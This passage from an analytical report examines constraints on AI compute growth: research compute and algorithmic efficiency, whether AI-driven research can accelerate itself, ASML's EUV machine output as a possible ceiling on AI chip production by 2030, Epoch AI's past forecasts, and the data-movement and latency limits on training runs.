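The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year. This makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption, although the second version is supposed to explain how that number responds to prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote a year later, calls their findings inconclusive. It also cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 percent for final training runs. That would make research compute nine times training compute rather than one-third of it, though the two sources may define research differently. A wrong ratio would be harmless if the true ratio were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies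 knows whether it was.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems could do more of the research without labs hiring more people, but they run on the same scarce chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research with a fixed number of chips and people. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems that do research, which can then improve the algorithms further. For progress to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to more than double efficiency, and AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough.

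The paper's central estimate is that doubling effort raises efficiency 2.1-fold, with a range of about 1.4 to 5.7. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of its simulations. But the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, and it gives a weight of only one-sixth to the scale-independent gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. If efficiency improved only at the rate of those gains, each doubling of effort would raise it by about 7 percent, and progress would slow.

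*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead examines how much a better model helps researchers. It measures models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By its calculation, progress would sustain itself if each additional point raised research productivity by 15 percent. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from AI over a period in which the company's models improved by 16 points, or about 9 percent per point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but the gain per point seems to be rising.

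The paper also describes a July 2026 experiment in which METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but spending more than a few thousand dollars per run brought little further gain. Spending on human experts kept producing improvements for longer. The agents may have run out of easy ideas while they still had compute left.

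### Does a shortage of compute make research more efficient?

The best argument that better algorithms can replace missing hardware is that researchers have had little reason to look for ones that make the most of a fixed amount of compute. While compute was growing fast, developers wanted algorithms that worked well at large scale, so the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found may be partly a result of abundant compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that a lasting limit would redirect research towards getting more out of small training runs, as academic labs already do. This fits Rosenberg's argument that bottlenecks focus engineers' attention, as DeepSeek's did when it developed ways to work around slow links between chips. The 61-fold differences between developers also suggest that many could save a lot of compute by adopting the best existing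 methods.

However, finding better algorithms seems to require a lot of compute, as OpenAI's 90 percent suggests. Small experiments can also be misleading. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements work at small scale but fail in large models. Other ideas only show their value in larger models. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have looked like a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. A company that doesn't run large experiments might therefore reject the ideas that would have helped it most.

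Some apparent efficiency gains also depend on somebody else's compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of Google's BERT with 3 percent of the training compute, but Google had to train BERT first. Distillation can help a company that is short of chips while others keep building larger models, but it would help much less if the whole industry ran short.

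The case for efficiency is therefore fairly strong for companies behind the frontier. Whether the leaders could keep advancing on fixed compute depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a company can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest, it can do a thousand times as many experiments with the same compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a direct test, in which AI companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, the paper also suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

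## Whether EUV machines will cap AI chip production by 2030

Better algorithms would matter most if the whole industry ran short of chips at once. In March 2026 Patel predicted this would happen by 2028 or 2029, because ASML can't build enough EUV machines, which print the finest layers of advanced chips. He calculated that the machines in use in 2030 could make enough chips for at most 200 gigawatts of new AI capacity a year. ASML has since said it plans to build more machines, so the limit is probably higher. But AI companies share the machines with makers of phones and PCs, so they could run short of chips well before total production reaches that limit.

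### From one gigawatt to 200

Patel bases his argument on how long each input takes to expand. Amazon has built data centres in as little as eight months, while a chip factory takes two to three years. Shortages of packaging, power and buildings should therefore end sooner than a shortage of chips. He expects EUV machines to be the slowest input to expand.

He then counts exposures, each of which is one pass of a whole wafer through a machine. A 3-nanometre wafer needs about 70 layers of printing, 20 of them with EUV. Patel gives the wafer counts in the table and a total of roughly 2 million exposures per gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips. The 5-nanometre figure is the midpoint of a range in Live in the Future's *ASML Builds 60 Machines a Year*, an unsigned analysis, and the DRAM figure is what remains of Patel's total.

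| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV exposures per wafer | Total exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.10 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | about 12 | 0.07 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 5 | 0.83 million |

Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = 591,000 exposures a year,

2,000,000 / 591,000 = 3.4 machines per gigawatt.

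Patel rounds this up to 3.5 EUV machines for each gigawatt of AI chips produced a year. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 machines, and he expected ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to roughly 700, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if every machine made only AI chips.

EUV machines are a tiny part of the cost of a data centre. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives revenue of $4.59 billion from 17 EUV machines, or $270 million each. At that price, the 3.5 machines needed per gigawatt cost just under $1 billion, while Patel puts a gigawatt of data centre at about $50 billion. AI companies could easily pay more for the machines, but ASML can't quickly build more of them even at higher prices.

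A ceiling of 200 gigawatts would still allow the AI capacity added per year to grow tenfold by 2030. Patel expects American companies to install about 20 gigawatts in 2026. If all of that needed as many exposures per gigawatt as Rubin, it would occupy 70 machines, about a quarter of the fleet. The growth would come partly from a larger fleet and partly from machines switching from other products to AI chips. Once every machine was making AI chips, growth would fall sharply. Adding 100 machines to 700 in a year would raise output by 14 percent, plus any gains in machine speed.

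Sam Altman of OpenAI wants to add a gigawatt of capacity a week in 2030, which would take about a quarter of Patel's total for all EUV machines. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data centres to add 84 gigawatts that year, or 42 percent of that total. In their forecast, EUV would limit AI only if more than half of the machines were making chips for other products.

### Checking the wafer counts

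A separate calculation supports the memory figure of about 170,000 wafers. A gigawatt can power 400,000 Rubin GPUs at 2.5 kilowatts each, and together they carry 120 million gigabytes of HBM. A wafer yields about 940 gigabytes at the density of SK Hynix's HBM3 if three-quarters of the dies and 89 percent of the stacks work. The HBM would therefore need nearly 130,000 wafers, and ordinary server memory could account for the other 40,000.

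The logic figure is harder to confirm. Those GPUs contain 800,000 large dies. Live in the Future assumes that a wafer yields about 30 good dies of this size. At that rate the GPUs need about 27,000 wafers, roughly half of Patel's 55,000. The rest would have to go to the processors, switches and network chips in the same racks, most of which Nvidia is also moving to 3 nanometres. If the true number of 3-nanometre wafers were a quarter below Patel's figure, a gigawatt would need 14 percent fewer exposures.

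EUV exposures per gigawatt may also rise before 2030. In *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (Benzinga, 2026), ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said memory makers were replacing multiple patterning with single EUV exposures because it costs less. If each DRAM wafer needed eight EUV exposures instead of five, a gigawatt would need 2.5 million exposures.

### Why 75 wafers an hour and not 220

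Patel's ceiling depends more on machine throughput than on any other input. ASML rates its current machine at 220 to 230 wafers an hour, about three times Patel's figure. If factories achieved 150, each gigawatt of chips would require half as many machines, and the ceiling would double to 400 gigawatts.

Part of the gap arises because the rating assumes a dose of 30 millijoules of light per square centimetre of wafer. Real layers often need a higher dose, which means a longer exposure. The number of photons that land on each spot varies at random, and this variation does more damage as features shrink. Semiconductor Engineering quotes the lithography specialist Harry Levinson, who says that chipmakers will need more photons per square centimetre to combat this.

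ASML's plans for a brighter light source allow a rough estimate of the effect. According to Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output* (2026), raising the power from 600 to 1,000 watts would let a machine process about 330 wafers an hour instead of 220. If the extra light shortens only the exposure, today's machine spends 13.6 seconds exposing each wafer and 2.7 seconds on everything else. Doubling the dose would then cut its output to 120 wafers an hour. An older model rated at 160 would process about 85. Waiting for wafers and printing test wafers could account for the gap between 85 and Patel's figure of 75, though he doesn't explain how he reached it.

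Actual chip production also suggests a low figure for exposures per machine. Live in the Future assumes 200 wafers an hour for 7,000 hours, or 1.4 million exposures per machine each year. At that rate, 250 machines would have made 350 million exposures in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world produced 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers for that year's chips. At 13 to 20 exposures each, those wafers would need only 40 to 70 million exposures. Memory chips are unlikely to have used the other 280 million or more.

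Even at Patel's rate, the same machines could have made 148 million exposures, far more than logic chips needed. Memory and research account for some of the difference, but some machines were probably idle for part of the year. If so, chipmakers already have spare capacity.

### ASML raises its plans

| Year | Machines Patel expected in March 2026 | ASML's plans since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | about 65 |
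| 2027 | 80 | about 85 |
| 2028 | – | about 110, perhaps a dozen more |
| 2030 | about 100 | no published target |

These figures cover ASML's standard EUV machines, of which it shipped 44 in 2025. In July, ASML (2026) announced the 30 percent increase for 2027 and said it was investigating another for 2028. The 2028 increase would take ASML past Patel's figure for 2030 two years early.

That still isn't enough for its customers. In April, Fouquet promised shareholders that ASML would not become the industry's bottleneck. In October, he acknowledged that supply would fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). ASML was then considering the extra dozen machines.

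The higher plans have a limited effect on the 2030 total because the existing fleet is large and the biggest additions come late. If production reaches 120 machines a year in 2029 and 2030, the fleet would grow from 275 machines to about 775, enough to support 220 gigawatts at Patel's throughput. If output kept growing by 30 percent a year until 2030, the fleet would reach about 865 machines and support up to 247 gigawatts.

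Both totals include machines that arrive too late to contribute to working servers by 2030. Live in the Future estimates that installing and testing a machine at the customer's factory takes four to six months. Finished wafers then take months more to become working servers. On Patel's path, there are about 600 machines at the end of 2029, enough for 170 gigawatts rather than 200.

### Why output grows slowly

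An EUV machine has four main parts. Cymer, an ASML company in San Diego, makes the light source, a site in Connecticut makes the stage that carries the mask, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. The two stages accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration due to gravity, yet successive layers on the wafer have to line up to within about 3 nanometres. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it.

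Patel expects production of all four parts to expand slowly, and calls making the optics "quite artisanal". The German company Zeiss coats each mirror with many extremely thin, even layers, and any flaw in the coating or the curve spoils the image. Patel puts its output at around a thousand mirrors a year, too few for mass production, and guesses that fewer than a thousand people do the work. New staff would need long training. Jacobs, in *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year*, adds that ASML has trouble finding workers in the Netherlands and that one missing component can stall final assembly.

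Patel also blames doubt about demand. He says the AI companies know how many chips they want, but Nvidia plans for somewhat fewer, and each supplier further down the chain lowers the figure again. Suppliers have had reason to be careful. Evertiq's *ASLM plans to adjust capacity to meet future demand* reports an earlier plan for capacity of 90 EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, well above the 65 that ASML now expects to ship. At the time, *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, from Patel's own firm SemiAnalysis, questioned both whether ASML could ship 90 and whether anyone would want them.

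That earlier plan may be one reason ASML has been able to expand so fast in 2026. Fouquet said in July that the company could reach 110 machines a year in its existing clean rooms. The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that ASML is doing this by cutting some tests and using research space for production.

Zeiss doesn't seem to be the limit for the next two years. Fouquet said so in October, and *ASML examining ways it can make more than 110 EUV tools* (Sterling) reports JPMorgan's view that the limit is how fast ASML can assemble the machines. Trumpf, which makes the lasers for the light source, told Reuters it was ready to meet ASML's demand for three years. Patel's account may fit the following years better. Once ASML has filled its clean rooms, it will need new ones, and *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) dates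 the first phase of ASML's second Dutch campus to 2029. Making many more machines there would also require more mirrors.

ASML has begun to protect itself against another collapse in orders. It now asks for down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, calls "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. It isn't yet accepting orders for 2029 and 2030, although some customers want to place them.

### Getting more from each machine

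Patel leaves speed improvements out of his calculation for simplicity, but they are probably the largest correction to it. ASML's next model, due in early 2027, can process 260 wafers an hour. Dassen estimates that with the newer models, 30 percent more machines in 2027 will add about 45 percent more wafer capacity. Chipmakers can also upgrade old machines, which Live in the Future expects to raise their speed by 30 to 40 percent.

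The 1,000-watt source should follow by 2030. It exists in a pre-series machine, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*. It would help most on layers that need a high dose of light. In the estimate above, it raises output by 50 percent at the rated dose and almost 60 percent at twice that dose.

Suppose the present fleet averages 200 wafers an hour by ASML's ratings, and its owners raise the throughput of half the machines by 35 percent. Suppose also that new machines run at 230 wafers an hour in 2026, 260 from 2027 to 2029 and 330 in 2030. The fleet's average in 2030 would then be about 30 percent higher than today. If throughput in real factories rises as much, the ceiling becomes 290 gigawatts.

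| Case | Machines in 2030 | Machines per gigawatt | Ceiling if all serve AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 700 | 3.5 | 200 GW |
| Patel's fleet with twice the throughput | 700 | 1.75 | 400 GW |
| ASML's newer plans | 775 | 3.5 | 220 GW |
| ASML's newer plans with 30% more throughput | 775 | 2.7 | 290 GW |

The last row is the most plausible, but 30 percent more exposures per gigawatt would cancel the gain in speed.

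ASML's High-NA machines gather light over a wider angle and can print some layers in one exposure instead of the two now needed. They will probably make little difference before 2030. The Business Times' *ASML extends chipmaking dominance as customers embrace High NA* reports that Samsung and SK Hynix will start using them in 2028 and TSMC in 2030. Intel, the first company to adopt them, has exposed just over a million wafers so far, less than 1 percent of the number the standard machines can expose in a year at Patel's rate.

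### Taking machines from phones and PCs

AI companies can also outbid other users of EUV, as they have for memory. The four largest AI chip designers used only about 12 percent of all advanced logic in 2025, so plenty of machine time could still move from other products to AI chips. Patel thinks little of this shift remains, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. His claim comes closest to being true for 3-nanometre wafers, since his firm expects Nvidia to buy more than 70 percent of them in 2027.

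TSMC may slow the shift of wafers to AI chips. According to Patel, it would rather use wafers for Amazon's general-purpose processor than for Amazon's AI chip, because it expects steadier demand for general-purpose processors.

At Patel's throughput, each additional tenth of a 775-machine fleet used for AI supports another 22 gigawatts a year. If AI had half of the machines in 2030, it could add 110 gigawatts that year, or about 145 with the faster machines. Either figure is a more realistic limit than 290 gigawatts because it leaves some machines for making other chips. Both exceed the 84 gigawatts forecast for the United States, but other countries will want AI chips too.

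### Going back to older light

Chipmakers could save EUV exposures by going back to multiple patterning with 193-nanometre immersion machines. ASML expects to ship about 130 of these in 2026 and plans the same percentage increases as for EUV. Memory is the best candidate for the switch, because its makers are adopting EUV partly to save money. If they printed half of their EUV layers with immersion machines instead, a gigawatt would need about 1.6 million exposures and Patel's ceiling would rise to 250 gigawatts, though wafers would spend longer in the factory. Chipmakers could plausibly make the switch by 2028 or 2029 if they planned for it in their next designs. 3D DRAM, which has several layers of memory cells within one die, might also reduce the need for fine printing, but nobody makes it in volume yet.

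Logic is harder. Patel's interviewer suggested designing new AI chips for TSMC's old 7-nanometre lines. At 16-bit precision, Nvidia's B100 is only about three times as fast as its 7-nanometre A100, and some of that gain comes from better design. The interviewer thought the old lines might supply another 50 to 100 gigawatts of AI chips.

Patel replied that peak speed is a poor guide because large models run on many chips at once. DeepSeek was already spreading its model over 160 GPUs more than a year earlier. Data moves within a chip at tens or hundreds of terabytes per second, at least ten times as fast as between chips. A 7-nanometre die does less work, so a model needs more dies and more of its data has to cross the slower links between them. Patel says that Blackwell's peak speed is only two or three times that of the older Hopper, but that it is about 20 times as fast when running DeepSeek's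 model at 100 tokens per second.

This example partly weakens Patel's point. He notes that Hopper and Blackwell use the same process node, so smaller transistors can't explain the gap between them. Nvidia achieved the gain with better links and packaging, and Patel accepts that designers could bring some of these improvements to a 7-nanometre chip.

The supply of 7-nanometre wafers is a firmer limit. The interviewer guessed that it was 150,000 a month, or 1.8 million a year. Rubin needs 55,000 logic wafers per gigawatt, so at that rate the supply would be enough for 33 gigawatts, but only if every current customer left. TSMC's N6, a refined 7-nanometre process, fits about half as many transistors per unit area as the process used for Rubin, so the chips might provide only as much computing power as about 15 gigawatts of Rubin. They would also need DRAM, which accounts for two-fifths of the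 EUV exposures. Allowing time for design, the chips could plausibly arrive in 2029. Patel thinks companies might make them if they become desperate enough for computing power.

Larger packages would reduce the communication problem by putting more dies close together. Nvidia's Blackwell has two dies per package, and the company plans four for Rubin Ultra in 2027. Tesla's Dojo put 25 on a package the size of a wafer, but had no room for HBM. As packages grow, cooling and memory bandwidth become harder to provide. Packaging also doesn't reduce the number of exposures per die, and designers can use the same packages for 3-nanometre chips. Larger packages should get more useful work from each gigawatt of chips by 2028 without raising the number of gigawatts that EUV machines can support.

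### Rival light sources

Researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory want to replace the carbon dioxide lasers in EUV machines with thulium lasers, which they believe could be 5 to 10 times as energy-efficient. The new lasers would still fire at tin droplets and would have to fit the rest of ASML's machine. Their main benefit would be lower power use, though they might also allow a brighter light source.

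Elon Musk favours a free-electron laser, which produces light from a beam of fast electrons. ASML sees no reason to try one because its present lasers have improved so much. Neither type of laser has a production date or would help ASML assemble machines faster, so both will probably contribute almost nothing by 2030. Patel expects Chinese engineers to have working EUV machines by then, but not to make many of them.

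### What to watch before 2030

Patel claims that AI companies can add at most 200 gigawatts in 2030, and that EUV machines will limit AI computing more than anything else. These claims could fail separately. The first would clearly be wrong if AI companies added 300 gigawatts that year while people still bought new phones. If they added only 80 gigawatts because they lacked electricity or paying customers, the second would be wrong, but the 200-gigawatt ceiling could still be correct.

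TSMC's statements are the best early evidence on the second claim. In July 2026 it said it didn't expect equipment supply to limit its expansion, which counts against Patel for now. A reversal by TSMC, or memory makers moving layers back to immersion machines, would suggest that EUV had become the tightest limit. Finished EUV machines waiting for a clean room or a power supply would suggest that it hadn't. Price rises are weaker evidence, since ASML has no competitor and has already agreed higher prices with its main customers for 2027 and 2028.

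The most useful number for estimating the ceiling would be how many wafers an EUV machine exposes per day in a working factory. An average near 150 wafers an hour would double Patel's estimate with no extra machines. A delay to the 1,000-watt light source would lower the later estimates.

ASML will update its long-term plans on 10 June 2027. A target well above 120 machines a year for 2029 and 2030 would raise the limit on AI chip production, provided Zeiss could supply the mirrors. Customers already wait more than a year for a machine after ordering it, then need months to install it, so an expansion announced after 2028 would come too late to add much to chip production in 2030.

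## How forecasts of AI compute have treated bottlenecks

Patel's EUV ceiling concerns a single input. Researchers have forecast total AI compute in two ways. Some extrapolate past growth and assume that suppliers will get past each bottleneck in time. Others estimate a ceiling for each input and take the lowest. Epoch AI has done both, and enough time has passed to compare its forecasts with what happened.

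### Extending the trend or finding the lowest ceiling

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, mostly extends recent trends, assuming that growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. The compute used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so Epoch AI projected a thousandfold increase by 2030. It examined investment, data, chips and electricity mainly to check whether anything would prevent this.

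The trends in the report can't all continue for long. Epoch AI expected installed AI computing capacity to grow 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold in five years, and estimated that one frontier training run used about 2.5 percent of it. If the computation in a run grows a thousandfold over those five years and runs don't last longer, a single run will need 39 percent of the world's capacity. After two more years at the same rates, it would need more than 100 percent.

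Basing a forecast on the lowest ceiling avoids this problem, but the forecast can easily be too high or too low. If four independent inputs each have an 80 percent chance of being sufficient, the chance that all four are sufficient is only 41 percent, so an analyst who judges them one at a time will be too optimistic. Overlooking ways to relieve a shortage will make the forecast too pessimistic.

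### Four limits on training in 2030

In August 2024 Epoch AI used this second method to ask whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030.

| Limit | Main assumption for 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power at sites across the US | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
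| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | 290–440 microseconds per layer | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips. Epoch AI assessed only technical feasibility and left open whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars that a cluster for such a run would cost.

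The power estimate starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP on a 27-megawatt cluster. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long:

27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) = 5.6 GW.

Epoch AI projected that American data centres would have 90 gigawatts of capacity in 2030 and that other uses would need 60 of those gigawatts. If one company had a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80 percent of its share into one training run, the run would have 8 gigawatts.

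Data is the most uncertain limit. Under the Chinchilla rule, developers use about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a run on D tokens takes 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D² FLOP. The roughly 500 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web would support a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Because compute rises with the square of the data, the 50-fold range in tokens becomes a range of more than a thousandfold in FLOP. Epoch AI counted images and video but left out text generated by AI models, which could raise the limit a lot.

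The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that power and chip production will probably allow compute to keep growing until 2030. It expects the largest training runs that year to need 4 to 16 gigawatts. The report only weakly confirms Epoch AI's forecast, because for chips it relies on a study that uses the same range as Epoch AI, 10 to 40 percent, for one company's share.

### The 2024 assumptions and what happened

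When Epoch AI wrote the study, TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60 percent a year through 2026. At that rate, capacity would have grown from about 34,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 87,000 at the end of 2026. AsiaAI.FYI estimates about 130,000 for the end of 2026. By that estimate, TSMC exceeded its plan by about half, but customers still couldn't get enough capacity.

Epoch AI's assumption about memory was less accurate. It expected HBM production to grow about as fast as packaging, although it cited one forecast of only 45 percent a year, and memory became the tighter limit in 2025. The study mentioned that memory makers were converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, but its model didn't include prices, so it couldn't have predicted that buyers of phones and PCs would bear much of the cost.

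Epoch AI deliberately assumed that developers would get no more power than utilities and analysts were forecasting. Its central estimate was that American data centres would add 50 gigawatts by 2030, or about 8 a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect 21 gigawatts in 2026 alone, most of it from the grid, since little on-site generation is running yet. But Epoch AI was too optimistic about new power plants. It thought developers could build gas plants in under two years for about $900 per kilowatt. The wait for large turbines alone is now about six years, and the plants cost about twice what it assumed.

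These errors partly cancelled out. Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips produced to grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and each chip's speed by 44 percent. Together, these rates imply that the computing power of new chips would grow 1.9- to 2.9-fold a year, and the measured figure since 2024 is about 2.5-fold. Epoch AI therefore predicted the total better than it predicted which input would be scarce. Power may still become the main limit by 2030, as Epoch AI expected.

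### Later reasons to expect a slowdown

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that scaling will slow because bigger projects take longer to build. xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, and a site ten times larger usually takes several years to build. Upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. If a company waits for results from one data centre before ordering another ten times as large, a two-year wait allows growth of 3.2-fold a year, while a four-year wait allows only 1.8-fold.

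Construction has since gone faster than that article assumed. It forecast that Meta's Hyperion site would pass 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) projects that Hyperion will have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which would take more than 2 gigawatts even with Rubin chips. According to the same page, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build.

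Training runs also can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, runs will reach that length around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

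A third limit is the leading companies' share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025 for all purposes, whereas the 2024 study had assumed that one company could put 26 percent into a single training run. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20 percent share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. To keep quadrupling their compute every year, companies would have to more than double their annual spending on AI chips and data centres each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

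### Why more chips mean more communication

Even a company with enough chips may not be able to use them all in one training run. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculated how large a three-month run could become before chips spent too much time waiting for data.

Suppose each chip in a large matrix multiplication multiplies two d by d blocks of numbers. The chip performs d³ multiplications but moves only about 3d² numbers. If developers spread the same work over eight times as many chips, d halves. Each chip then does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, so the traffic per multiplication doubles. An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic needs blocks about 900 numbers wide for its memory to keep up with the arithmetic. Links between servers are slower than memory, so they require much larger blocks.

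Developers can divide a run among chips in several ways, each with its own drawback. If groups of chips train on different text, they have to combine their proposed changes to the weights after every batch. Chips that share one matrix have to add up partial results at every layer. If developers put successive layers on different chips, the later chips wait for the earlier ones. In very large clusters, the most efficient arrangement combines all three methods.

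Larger batches give each chip more work between exchanges. But a batch only provides an estimate of how the weights should change, and beyond a certain size more text hardly improves the estimate. In a common approximation, progress per update is proportional to

1 / (1 + n/b),

where b is the batch size and n measures how noisy the estimate is. A batch of size n makes half the maximum possible progress. Doubling it costs twice as much compute and makes only a third more progress.

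### Limits from bandwidth and from delay

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that H100s in servers of eight maintain at least 80 percent of a single chip's efficiency in training runs of up to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. In larger runs, the links between servers can't move data fast enough, and efficiency falls below that level. Developers can still train a bigger model by adding chips, but each chip contributes less.

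Delay sets a firmer limit, near 2 × 10^31 FLOP. For each update, the data has to pass through every layer in order, forwards and then backwards. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 layers, with four matrix multiplications per layer in the two passes together. Each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, however small it is, because of delays in the chip and the network. With batches of 4 million tokens,

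time per update = 100 × 4 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds,

updates in three months = 7.8 million seconds / 3.6 milliseconds = 2.2 billion,

tokens = 2.2 billion × 4 million = 8.7 × 10^15,

parameters = tokens / 20 = 4.3 × 10^14,

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 2.3 × 10^31 FLOP.

Adding chips doesn't raise this limit, because the steps have to happen one after another, as in Amdahl's law. The limit is very sensitive to the assumptions. Halving the delay allows twice as many updates, and therefore twice as much text and a model twice as large, so the limit rises fourfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust their estimate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. The 2024 Epoch AI study drew on their work and got a similar range, partly because its changes to their assumptions happened to offset each other. It assumed batches of 60 million tokens and runs of up to nine months, which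 raise the limit, but also about ten times as much delay per layer, which lowers it.

### How the limits could move

Larger batches could raise the limits most. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the largest useful batch grows with the sixth root of training compute, but DeepSeek researchers have reported growth closer to the cube root. If the DeepSeek researchers are right, chips would stay busy in runs of up to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, far beyond anything a company could afford, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic. Models with fewer, wider layers would also raise the limits, but little research shows how much quality they would lose.

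Better connections would help less, and mostly in combination.

| H100 cluster | Chips stay busy up to (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Existing links | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 10^29 |
| Fast links between all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
| Fast links and a tenth of the delays | 5 × 10^31 |

Optical links can extend fast connections beyond a single server or rack. Huawei already uses them to join 384 chips, compared with the eight H100s per server in the calculation. They do little to reduce the delays, though, because most of the 9 microseconds comes from the chips and network equipment. A signal crosses 100 metres of fibre in half a microsecond.

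Developers could also exchange data less often. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before they combine their results. In tests on small models, this cut communication about 500-fold with little loss of quality. It is most useful for spreading a run over distant data centres. According to the 2024 study, two sites connected through a single current switch would need about five seconds to exchange updates for a model with 16 trillion parameters. This would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Exchanging updates a tenth as often would allow a run about ten times larger, if the model learned equally well. But each group still has to work through the model's layers in order, so exchanging updates less often does not reduce the delay within an update.

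Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the most of any run with a public estimate and one-fortieth of the bandwidth limit. If training compute grows fivefold a year from mid-2025, developers would reach that limit in late 2027, although newer systems with more chips on fast links should raise it. Developers may run out of money before delay limits them, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices for H100s.

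### Did growth slow during the shortages?

| Measure | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | about 6-fold | 2023 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Total computing power of all AI chips sold | about 3-fold | 2025 |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3-fold | since August 2024 |
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5-fold | since 2020 |

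Growth in new computing power slowed sharply after 2023, but the shortages don't explain the slowdown well, because packaging was already the bottleneck in 2023, when growth was fastest. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100s in the first quarter of that year and 422,000 in the fourth. Sales were starting from a low base, and ChatGPT had just set off a rush of orders.

Epoch AI finds some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant. They may also reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. According to a headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from 18 November 2026, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. The same analysis finds that capacity for running AI agents, which also takes memory and the links between chips into account, grew 4.6-fold.

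The shortages probably did hold growth below what buyers wanted. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 percent in the early months of 2026, even though chips were improving. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is therefore compatible with a serious bottleneck, because buyers paid more and suppliers expanded. Performance per dollar improved by about 49 percent a year, which implies that the rest of the growth came from spending, which rose by nearly 70 percent a year.

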